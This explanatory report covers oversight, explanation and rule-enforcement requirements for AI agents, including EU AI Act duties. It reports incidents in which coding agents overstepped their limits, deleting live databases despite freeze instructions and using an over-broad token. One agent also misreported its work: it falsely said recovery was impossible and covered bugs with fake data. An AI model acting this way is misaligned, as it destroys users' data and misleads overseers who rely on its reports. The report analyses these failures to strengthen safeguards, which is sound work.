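# Procedural requirements for explainability and human oversight in agentic AI systems

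## AI agents and the procedural requirements placed on them

An AI agent is software that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal. Most current agents run on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but they can also change a customer's record, run code, send an email or pay money out. There is no single agreed definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead lists some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps as common features.

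Organisations are responsible for what their AI agents do, and lawmakers, regulators and standards bodies have begun to specify what that involves. Much of what they require is procedural, meaning that it concerns how an organisation runs, records, explains and supervises an agent, and only indirectly whether the results are good. The requirements cover three areas: rule enforcement, which means having a way to stop the agent from breaking the rules; explanation, which means being able to find out why it acted as it did; and human oversight, which means that people can question it, override it and switch it off.

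### How an agent works

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her $40 back.

The core of the agent is a model that reads and writes text. The shop's developers add standing instructions that set out the agent's role and the refund policy (refunds within 30 days, nothing above $200 without a manager). They also add memory, which is stored information from earlier steps or conversations, and tools, which connect the model to other systems. This agent has one tool for looking up orders, one for issuing refunds and one for sending emails.

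The agent works in a cycle of planning, acting and observing. The model reads the complaint and writes a plan to find the order, check it against the policy, pay the refund and confirm it. Then it writes a request to use the order tool. An ordinary program around the model reads the request, runs the lookup and adds the result, one $40 kettle delivered twelve days ago, to the text that the model reads next. Based on that result, the model requests the refund, reads the payment confirmation and requests the email. If the lookup had found no such order, the plan would have changed, and the customer might have received a question instead of money. The cycle repeats until the model reports the task complete or something stops it.

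The model writes a request for an action, such as a payment, and other software carries it out. Before that happens, a component outside the model, called an enforcement point, can allow the action, block it or escalate it to a person. This stage is also a good place to write the trace, the ordered record of the agent's inputs, plans, tool calls, approvals and results.

### Action-space and autonomy

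Two shops could run this agent on the same model and face quite different risks. IMDA distinguishes two reasons for this, action-space and autonomy. Action-space is the set of actions an agent can take, which is determined by its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent decides what to do next without a person's involvement, which depends on its instructions and on when people step in. A shop can change the agent's action-space without changing its autonomy. If it removes the refund tool and leaves the order lookup, the action-space shrinks and the agent can no longer lose the shop's money directly. If it adds a web browser, the action-space grows to nearly anything a person can do online.

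Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can take separately from how capable the agent is. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and very little power. An agent with many tools that keeps pausing for feedback is the reverse. (They call the range of what an agent can do its "agency", which is near enough to action-space.) Their scale has five user roles. IMDA cites it and sets out four levels of human involvement, which would look like this for the refund agent:

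| Level | What a person does | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | A clerk approves each lookup, payment and email |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps; can pause the agent or take over at any time | A clerk approves each payment and can take over the case |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures | A manager approves refunds above $200 |
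| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing; may audit afterwards | The shop checks a sample of refunds each month |

At the top level of Feng and colleagues' scale, an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the scale to regulated settings and allows the observer to intervene. Two agents with the same label may therefore differ in whether anyone can correct them partway through a task or only shut them down.

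Officials also use older terms for human oversight. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to ensure it. A June 2026 consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, briefly defines the terms. A human in the loop approves each of the AI's decisions. A human on the loop intervenes periodically or where necessary. A human in command decides how much autonomy the system gets, sets its limits and manages its overall impact. With a $200 limit, the shop's manager is in the loop for a $300 refund and at most on the loop for a $40 one. Whoever chose the limit was in command, and somebody has to do that job at every level in the table.

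Developers can set an agent's action-space and autonomy separately, but Safin and Balta argue that they should consider the two together. With more autonomy, people have fewer chances to catch errors, so the range of actions has to shrink to what the model can handle reliably alone. An agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard can run with high autonomy because it cannot alter any official record. An agent that files contracts by itself is the hardest case to justify. Safin and Balta's argument is design reasoning with worked examples, and they present their diagram of the trade-off as a sketch with no formula behind it, though the trade-off matches common sense. They also point out that whether an action can be reversed doesn't depend on who authorises it, so a manager's approval of a payment to the wrong account does not help recover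 the money.

### Procedural and substantive requirements

Suppose a regulator suspects that the refund agent turns away people whom the shop ought to pay. It could order the shop to refuse refunds fairly, which is a substantive requirement because it concerns the outcome. Or it could order the shop to keep a record of every refusal, which is a procedural requirement because it concerns how the shop runs the agent. This is a working definition, since official texts rarely name the distinction and many mix the two kinds of requirement.

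Outsiders can check whether a procedure was followed more easily than whether a decision was fair. An auditor can compare the number of refusals with the number of records in an afternoon, but to check fairness she needs an agreed standard and a view on the merits of each case. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) argues that institutions have long governed physicians, judges and financial officers through requirements at the point of action, without monitoring their deliberation. This precedent is attractive for AI agents, because nobody can reliably read their deliberation.

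Recent guidance contains many procedural requirements. In a checklist, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) asks organisations to define human oversight clearly, document it, and support it with training and technical safeguards. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examined UK rules for online platforms, data protection law, UK financial regulation and the EU's AI Act. They found that all of them rely mainly on governance processes for identifying risks, putting safeguards in place, monitoring for failure and making improvements. They worry that these processes assume people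 can foresee what the technology will do, which is often not the case with agents.

An organisation can also follow a procedure and still do harm. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax data against the income that welfare recipients had reported. Discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices throughout, but management rewarded volume, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

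The EDPS calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A rule that requires effective oversight in this sense is procedural in form but includes a substantive test. It is stricter than a purely procedural rule, but it loses some of the ease of checking that makes procedural rules attractive.

### What each requirement needs from the others

Rule enforcement means making an agent follow stated rules through a mechanism that can block its actions. An instruction such as "Never refund more than $200" is not enough, because the model processes it as text like any other and may fail to follow it after a long conversation or a cleverly worded complaint. A payment tool that rejects any amount above $200 enforces the limit regardless of what the model writes. IMDA recommends such hard limits over prompts.

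An explanation is an account of why an agent acted as it did, in terms its audience can use. The refused customer needs to hear that her order was 45 days old and the limit is 30. An auditor also needs to know how faithful the account is, meaning how far it reflects what produced the refusal. Many models write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, but Reed and colleagues warn that it "has no necessary connection with the truth". A sound explanation therefore relies on records from outside the model, and an enforcement point can supply both what the order lookup returned and which rule blocked the payment.

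Of the procedural requirements, human oversight depends most on the others. The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers must have a means to intervene, the information they need to judge the system's decisions, real freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role. Enforcement provides the means to intervene, since a manager's "stop" command has no effect if the payment tool keeps accepting requests. Explanations provide the information, while freedom and intentions have to come from the organisation. Poland's employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the authority to change its classifications. According to the EDPS, excessive workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines kept them from doing so effectively, and some local managers discouraged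 or prohibited overrides. Enforcement also depends on people, who must write the rules and decide the cases that the enforcement point escalates.

Even well-equipped overseers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient scrutiny, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions by name. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, summarised by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Explanations can make the problem worse. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients based on written descriptions. Their choices were significantly less accurate when they saw wrong machine recommendations with limited but easily readable explanations. Both experiments tested experts on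 single recommendations, so applying the results to a clerk who approves an agent's payments takes some extrapolation. But a clerk with a long queue has less time to question each recommendation than a radiologist in a study, and probably less training.

Certification, one of two further measures that support all three requirements, is a third party's attestation that a system or organisation meets a stated standard. A certifier could try to get a $300 refund past the block, read a sample of traces and check who responds to approval requests. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. A change to the tools or the environment can invalidate the certificate, so certificates could quickly go out of date. Standards may also leave open how a control should be implemented. *Deontic Policies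 for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) observes that AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, includes a control against unauthorised agent actions but does not specify the runtime mechanism.

Governance literacy is the knowledge people need to use, supervise and answer for an AI system under the rules that apply to it. The shop's clerk needs to know the refund policy, how the agent tends to go wrong, and that she is free to say no.

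### Why many steps strain the rules

When a system only gives an output, such as a credit score or a suggested diagnosis, a person reads it and, at least in theory, decides what to do before anything happens. Reed and colleagues point out that this keeps responsibility with the person, as the rules presuppose. An agent acts directly, then acts again based on the result.

Errors compound over the steps of a task. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct and errors are independent, an agent has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of completing 20 steps without an error. At 95% per step, the chance falls to 36%. This estimate is crude because real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, and because one mistake can cause others. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that causes later steps to order far too much stock, or too little. Each later step may be correct given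 its input, so a reviewer who sees only the final order form might find nothing wrong with it and would need the trace to locate the fault.

Some actions are also hard to reverse. A bank can fix a wrong credit score before it lends, but it cannot unsend an email, and it may need the recipient's help to recover a payment. Safin and Balta rank final submissions and payments above drafts and pending records because reversing a completed filing requires a formal cancellation or an appeal. Rules that rely on later review are much less effective for such actions, so the control has to operate before the action takes effect. Reed and colleagues conclude that retrospective supervision becomes ineffective for managing risk.

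Human oversight is difficult because people cannot review everything an agent does. Suppose a shop's agent handles 2,000 refund requests a day and takes five actions on each. At twenty seconds per approval, reviewing every action would take about 56 hours a day, the work of seven full-time clerks, and twenty seconds allows only a cursory check. Scrutiny also declines as requests pile up, a problem called approval fatigue. Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in a 1983 paper quoted by the EDPS. Organisations automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine, which she called "an impossible task".

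Someone therefore has to choose which actions a person sees. One option is the approval checkpoint, where the agent must wait for a person's decision before it acts. Safin and Balta contrast fixed checkpoints with escalation, in which the agent pauses when its confidence is low or the case falls outside its remit. Escalation saves more labour, but it relies on the agent to recognise its own limits. The EDPS considers it unsafe to assume that automated systems will hand over unusual cases unless designers have built in a way to do so. Feng and colleagues list how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval as an open question. A fixed checkpoint doesn't rely on the agent's judgement, but it can miss losses that build up through small actions. The shop's $200 limit would catch a single bad $300 refund but let through a thousand bad $40 refunds, totalling $40,000.

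## The Replit database deletion of July 2025

In July 2025 Replit's AI coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user told it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. He recovered it by 19 July, so the harm was modest. But enforcement, explanation and oversight all failed in this incident, and Replit then changed the product in ways that its public documentation describes.

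The user was Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. The agent belonged to Replit, which lets people build and publish software from a browser. Many of Replit's customers can't program. They describe what they want in ordinary language and the agent writes the code, a practice known as vibe coding.

### What happened

Lemkin posted about the project almost daily on X. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reproduces a report by the technology news site The Register that presents many of his posts in order. On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan and was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. Then he began to complain that the agent was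 covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

Lemkin announced the deletion on 18 July in a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. He wrote that the agent had deleted the production database (the live data behind a published app) at the end of the previous day. The deletion therefore probably happened on 17 July, though some coverage gives the 18th. He had already declared a "code and action freeze", a stop on all changes.

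SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and "1,196+" company profiles. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes a message from the agent that gives the same figures, so they may have come from the agent. Lemkin also complained about a separate error, a 4,000-record database of fictional people.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. He resumed building and tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, but reported that the agent broke it within seconds. The same day, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. He called this "unacceptable" and, NDTV reported, promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

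Nearly all of this account comes from the two parties. The news reports rest on their posts and on Lemkin's screenshots of the chat, not on a log of the commands the agent ran. Masad confirmed the deletion, but smaller points remain unclear. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in the Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Lemkin played down the stakes. According to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*, he said that the data was real but the app was a demo, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work. One customer's experience also can't show how often Replit's agent behaved this way.

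### The freeze was only an instruction

Software teams usually enforce a freeze by removing permissions. An administrator locks the code or restricts who can publish, and the system then rejects changes even from a colleague who has forgotten about the freeze. Lemkin typed his freeze into a chat, so the agent kept its access to the database no matter how many warnings he added. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but in The Register's report, Lemkin's remark about them follows the passage on fictional people, so they may have concerned those people instead of the freeze.

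The agent could reach the live data because, as Heise reported, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production. Any experiment in development therefore ran on the published app's records. SaaStr accepts some blame for never imagining such a setup. If Replit had given the agent read-only access, the database would have rejected the delete command, much as the shop's payment tool rejects a refund above $200. A lock on the code alone would not have helped, because deleting records does not change any code.

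By his own account, Lemkin could not have added that block himself. He wrote that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps like Replit. Masad did not dispute this when he replied that the company had heard the "code freeze" pain "loud and clear". An enforcement rule that placed the duty only on the user would have required Lemkin to provide something that only Replit could.

Better models probably follow instructions like Lemkin's code freeze more often, but a user who relies on an instruction still has to guess how often the model will follow it. Lemkin had evidence that Replit often ignored such instructions, since his post of 18 July complained that it was "constantly ignoring code freezes". Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, said in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* that developers should never rely on AI guardrails alone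 and could use the governance models they already know.

### The agent's account of events

Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin asking the agent after the deletion whether it had deleted the entire database "without permission during a code and action freeze". The agent said it had, and later added that it "panicked instead of thinking". When he asked it to score the severity of its actions, it answered 95 out of 100.

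These messages explain little about why the agent deleted the database, although much of the coverage treated them as a confession. Lemkin's question already contained most of the answer, so the agent's agreement added almost nothing. Some of what the agent wrote can be checked against other evidence, such as Masad's statement, but its claim that it "panicked" can't be. SaaStr's account is more useful because it describes the agent seeing database queries come back empty and then running destructive commands. A trace of those queries, their results and the commands that followed would give an investigator a starting point, and might show, for instance, whether the agent had treated the database as already empty.

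The false statement about the rollback was more dangerous because Lemkin had to decide what to do next based on it. SaaStr writes that it "nearly prevented data recovery". TechTarget reports that Masad attributed the error to the agent's lack of access to the proper internal documentation. If so, the agent gave a confident answer about recovery when it had no sound basis for any answer.

Lemkin could have found the right answer in Replit's "quick start" documentation, which, as The Stack pointed out, described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. But a person who has just lost a database will naturally ask the assistant that has been doing the work. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew about AI systems, he would have challenged what the agent told him.

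### No approval before the deletion

Lemkin had asked for an approval checkpoint. In its messages, the agent cited a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025), and another that allowed "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware. These instructions required human approval for every change, but the agent's own output determined whether it stopped to ask, and no software blocked the command until Lemkin answered. He may not have been watching, since one of his posts suggests he found the data missing when he came back to the project after a break.

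A real checkpoint would probably have saved the data if Replit had worded it well. Many people use the product because they can't program, and a raw database command would mean little to them. A warning that the next step would delete 1,206 live records would be hard to misread, particularly for someone who had just declared a freeze. Such a prompt would add little to approval fatigue, because bulk deletions of live data should be rare.

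The deletion was reversible only because the platform had kept an earlier copy, which Lemkin did not know he could use. A designer who classifies actions as reversible or irreversible therefore has to check whether a backup exists, whether it works, and whether the person in charge can find it.

### What Replit changed

Replit's main change was to separate the development database, where the agent experiments, from the production database. Masad announced it on 20 July as a way to prevent such deletions "categorically", and within days Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the split applied to all new apps. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data only through a read-only copy. This is rule enforcement, because the restriction applies regardless of what a user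 types or the model writes.

Replit took longer to fix older apps. Under its previous database system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Replit shut these shared databases down on 8 June 2026, more than ten months after Masad's announcement. The restriction covers only the production database that Replit manages. If a user also connects an app to an outside database, that database's safety depends on what access the user has given the agent.

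Replit also added a human oversight checkpoint at publishing, because separation would be of little use if the agent could push destructive changes through with each new version. When an update alters the structure of the live database, the publishing screen flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy, and applies the changes only after the user approves. The user still has to pay attention, because if she renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when prompted, Replit drops the data in it.

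The planning-only mode has had more problems. Replit (2025) introduced it as Plan mode on 5 September. In *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode*, Sawers (2025) wrote that the agent could inspect code, search documentation and propose a list of tasks, but could not change code or data until the user pressed "Start Building". The mode therefore combined enforcement with a checkpoint. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a freeze, and it did depend on the user to select the mode and stay in it. Replit later disclosed, in its changelog entry *April 3, 2026* (2026), that turning on Plan mode mid-conversation had been "silently ignored" until the company fixed the problem. An affected user would have thought that the agent was blocked from making changes when it was not, which is arguably worse than knowing that it was restrained only by an instruction.

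Replit has since retired the switch. On its help page about planning, it now tells users to ask for a plan in plain language and to "say explicitly when you want a plan without changes". Users who want to freeze the code must again rely on the agent to follow a request, which is the kind of safeguard that failed Lemkin. The consequences should be smaller now, because an agent that ignores the request can damage the code and the development data but not the managed production database.

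Replit also improved restoration. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the platform automatically saves snapshots of the code, files, conversation and connected databases while the agent works. Replit calls these snapshots "checkpoints", but they don't require anyone's approval. Restoration supports human oversight by letting a person correct a mistake afterwards, but it doesn't prevent the mistake.

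To improve the agent's explanations, Replit gave it access to the internal documentation so that it could tell users which recovery options existed. SaaStr thought this might prevent a repeat of the false rollback claim, which seems right, because an agent with better information about the product is more likely to answer questions about it correctly. But the documentation does not make the agent's account of its own behaviour more faithful, and its explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking" would be just as hard to check today.

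### A similar deletion in April 2026

On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent ran into a login problem in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, and used an access token with broad permissions to send a command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The command deleted both the database and the backups stored with it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* says the deletion took nine seconds, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports an outage of 30 hours. Railway's chief executive helped restore data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire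 Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). As with Replit, most of the story comes from a post on X by the customer, here PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

Two of the three gaps recurred. Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked. But the token allowed the deletion, and Railway carried it out without waiting for a person's approval. There is less evidence about explanation. The agent produced another confession, including the line that Live Science used as its headline, but the reports do not describe a false claim about recovery like the one that misled Lemkin. PocketOS already had the separation between test and live systems that Replit introduced after its own incident. That separation failed because the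 agent could use a token that worked on both, and the backups also failed because the same command could delete them.

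## Human oversight and explanation under EU law

The EU's AI Act contains detailed rules on human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The rules would probably not have covered Replit's agent or the one that deleted PocketOS's data, because writing software for a small company is not a high-risk use. The Act does class screening job applicants as high-risk. An agent that does this can reject hundreds of people in a night, few of whom will ever find out why. The Act sets duties on logging, instructions, oversight and explanation for such an agent, though the EU postponed most of these duties in July 2026.

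Suppose a software company sells a recruitment agent, and a logistics firm uses it to fill ten accounting jobs. Nine hundred people apply. Overnight, the agent reads the applications, checks qualifications against a professional register, scores each candidate out of 100, emails a rejection to everyone below 60 and books interviews with the best thirty. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider because it develops the system and puts it on the market, and the logistics firm is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work.

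### Which agents the AI Act covers

The Act defines AI systems as including machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy", which is broad enough to cover agents. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose. AI counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a third-party assessment. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and migration. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. A program that only ranks CVs can therefore be high-risk, while a coding agent that runs all weekend without supervision, or one that handles refunds, usually is not.

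Many agents are sold as general-purpose products rather than specifically for recruitment. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, high-risk uses would count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents it as broadly usable and does not consistently exclude those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing shows the agent sorting CVs. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), calls this a very significant expansion that could bring in chatbots and agentic systems. If the provider of a general-purpose agent did exclude recruitment but an employer screens applicants with it anyway, the employer may itself take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

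Under the draft, the logistics firm can't avoid the high-risk class by having a recruiter confirm each rejection. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that human involvement has no effect on classification because it doesn't change a system's purpose or the area of its use. High-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. Hogan Lovells adds that the human role can still be part of the case for an exemption under Article 6(3), which covers some Annex III systems, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already finished. A tool that only checks accreditations against an official register might qualify. The recruitment agent almost certainly would not, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people, and scoring someone's fitness for a job is profiling.

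Splitting an agent into parts would not avoid high-risk classification either. If one component read the CVs, another scored them and a third sent the emails, the draft would treat them as a single system wherever their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that this extends to agents that coordinate linked actions. According to another firm, Cuatrecasas (2026), the draft regards analysing and filtering job applications as one high-risk continuum. This seems the right approach for agents, because a trivial component may send the rejection while the one that produced the score never contacts anyone.

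The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. They also appear to still be a draft, on which consultation closed on 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission intended to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the deadline for the final version as August 2027.

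### The new dates

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the recruitment agent. For Annex I systems, such as AI built into regulated products, the rules now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in appointing national supervisory authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum found that several countries had still not appointed theirs. It also judged that the amendment left the Act's core obligations unchanged.

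Under a further concession, if the provider puts the recruitment agent on the market before December 2027, the Act will apply to its operators only once the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This rule was perhaps reasonable for machines with a fixed design, but agents change all the time, and a new underlying model or a new tool for sending job offers would probably count as a significant change. Even so, the rule gives providers a reason to launch early and describe each update as minor.

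### Logs and instructions

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and monitor it in use. The Act lists what a log must contain for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, but not for recruitment. The list includes the times of each use and the people who verified the result.

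The provider of the recruitment agent must therefore decide for itself which events matter. It could record only the final score and the email for each applicant and argue that this is enough. That log would show that the agent rejected Ms Novak with a score of 58, but not that the register lookup had timed out and the agent had treated her as unqualified. A full trace, including the tool calls and their results, would show this. Article 12 calls for traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and there is a strong argument that an agent which rejects people needs to record how it reached each decision. But this is an interpretation, and an auditor could not simply check the log against a list of required fields.

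The deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short, because the right to an explanation, discussed below, has no time limit in the text. An applicant could ask in the seventh month about a decision whose logs the deployer has lawfully deleted.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions cover the intended purpose, the tested level of accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. When appropriate, they also state how the system performs for specific groups of people, which would help a firm concerned about discrimination in hiring.

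An accuracy figure for an agent needs more explanation than one for a classifier. The provider might report that the agent reads 99% of qualifications correctly, but the firm needs to know how often the whole process, from reading to email, produces the wrong result. The figure also depends on the agent's tools. If the firm connects a different professional register, the tested accuracy may no longer hold, and the instructions should warn of that. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the clause alone does not guarantee that the system has this ability.

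### The five abilities in Article 14

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The list suits a system that gives a person a result to read, and each item needs some adapting to apply to an agent that acts on its own results.

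Point (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring its operation to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. The firm's recruiter would need to know, for instance, that the agent often misjudges foreign qualifications. She would also need a view of the whole batch. If the register goes down and the agent rejects everyone it reads in the next hour, each rejection will look ordinary on its own, and she will only be able to spot the problem by looking at them together.

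Under point (b), the overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, which is a modest requirement. Experience did not protect the radiologists in the mammogram study from this bias, and a warning on the screen is unlikely to do much better. The firm could test whether its recruiter is checking the scores by planting a few applications with obviously wrong ones and counting how many she catches. Article 14 does not expressly require such a test.

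Point (c) concerns interpreting the output correctly, taking into account the available tools and methods. Ms Novak's score of 58 put her two points below the cut-off. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so if the agent scored her application five more times, it might return anything from 53 to 64. A recruiter who sees only "58, reject" will take the score as exact, but one who sees the range will know that Ms Novak had a roughly even chance of passing.

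Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This is easy when the output is a score on a screen. Once the agent has sent a rejection, the recruiter can write to Ms Novak and reopen her application, but she may already have accepted another job. The provider could hold rejections in a queue until the following afternoon so that the recruiter can override them before they are sent. The agent would still save most of the labour.

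Point (e) requires a way to intervene or to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. A typed instruction like Lemkin's freeze would not meet this requirement, so the control has to cut off the agent's tools. The safe state is harder to define. If the recruiter presses stop when the agent has scored 400 people, rejected 250 of them and booked twelve interviews, the software has halted safely in the engineering sense, but the 500 people whose applications it has not read face a shorter list of interview slots. The provider has to decide in advance what happens to the queued emails and the bookings.

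None of the five points requires a person to approve each rejection. The Act requires a similar check for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. For recruitment, a human on the loop could be enough under Article 14 if that person can do what the five points list in practice.

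### The employer's duties

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the logistics firm, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A separate duty on AI literacy covers staff more widely. These conditions overlap with those the EDPS took from Sterz and colleagues. Article 14 should provide the information and the means to intervene, and Article 26 adds the authority to override. "Support" should surely include time, although the text does not mention it.

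An inspector can check some of this from documents, such as the overseer's name and training record. Authority is harder to check this way because an overseer can have it on paper but not in practice, as Poland's employment advisers did. An inspector would learn more from the number of overrides and what happened to the recruiters who made them. A low number may only mean that the agent is good, but zero overrides in 20,000 applications would be worth questioning.

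The firm must also follow the instructions for use and monitor the agent. If it has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the agent and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The firm must also tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system, because an applicant who believes that a recruiter read her CV has no reason to ask about an agent.

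Two different supervisors may be responsible for checking all this. The 2026 amendment gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive power over most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a large AI laboratory sold the recruitment agent, the AI Office would supervise the laboratory, and the logistics firm's national authority would supervise the firm. A fault in the oversight arrangements could easily fall between the two supervisors, for example if the laboratory provided a stop control but the firm never told the recruiter.

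### The applicant's right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a right to the person affected by a decision, whereas the duties described so far run between companies and regulators. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

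Ms Novak could ask for an explanation even if the decision was not fully automated, for example if a recruiter rejected her after looking at the agent's score. The firm would have to tell her that an agent scored her application, how the recruiter used the score, and what counted against her. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. "Your profile did not match our requirements" would not meet that standard, but "we found no entry for you in the accountants' register" would, because she could respond by sending a copy of her certificate.

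It is unclear whether a "clear and meaningful" explanation must also be faithful. The agent could write a fluent paragraph citing her limited experience when the failed lookup had decided the outcome. It would be hard to call that explanation meaningful once someone discovered the real reason, but she could not discover it from the paragraph alone.

On the face of the text, Article 86 already applies, though its starting date is hard to establish. Under the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the whole Act applies from 2 August 2026 apart from listed exceptions. The exception that sets later dates for high-risk systems covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives 2 August 2026 for Article 86, but lists the later dates for Article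 12.

Someone rejected in December 2026 would still have trouble using the Article 86 right to an explanation. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the provisions postponed to December 2027. She could argue that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the list already exists. The rule for older systems is a further obstacle, because it exempts them from the whole Act, not only Chapter III, until their design changes significantly. On balance, the right appears to be formally in force but to have little practical effect until December 2027, though a court could read the text differently.

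Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Researchers at AlgoSoc argue that this makes it secondary to the equivalent right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. For now, Ms Novak has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

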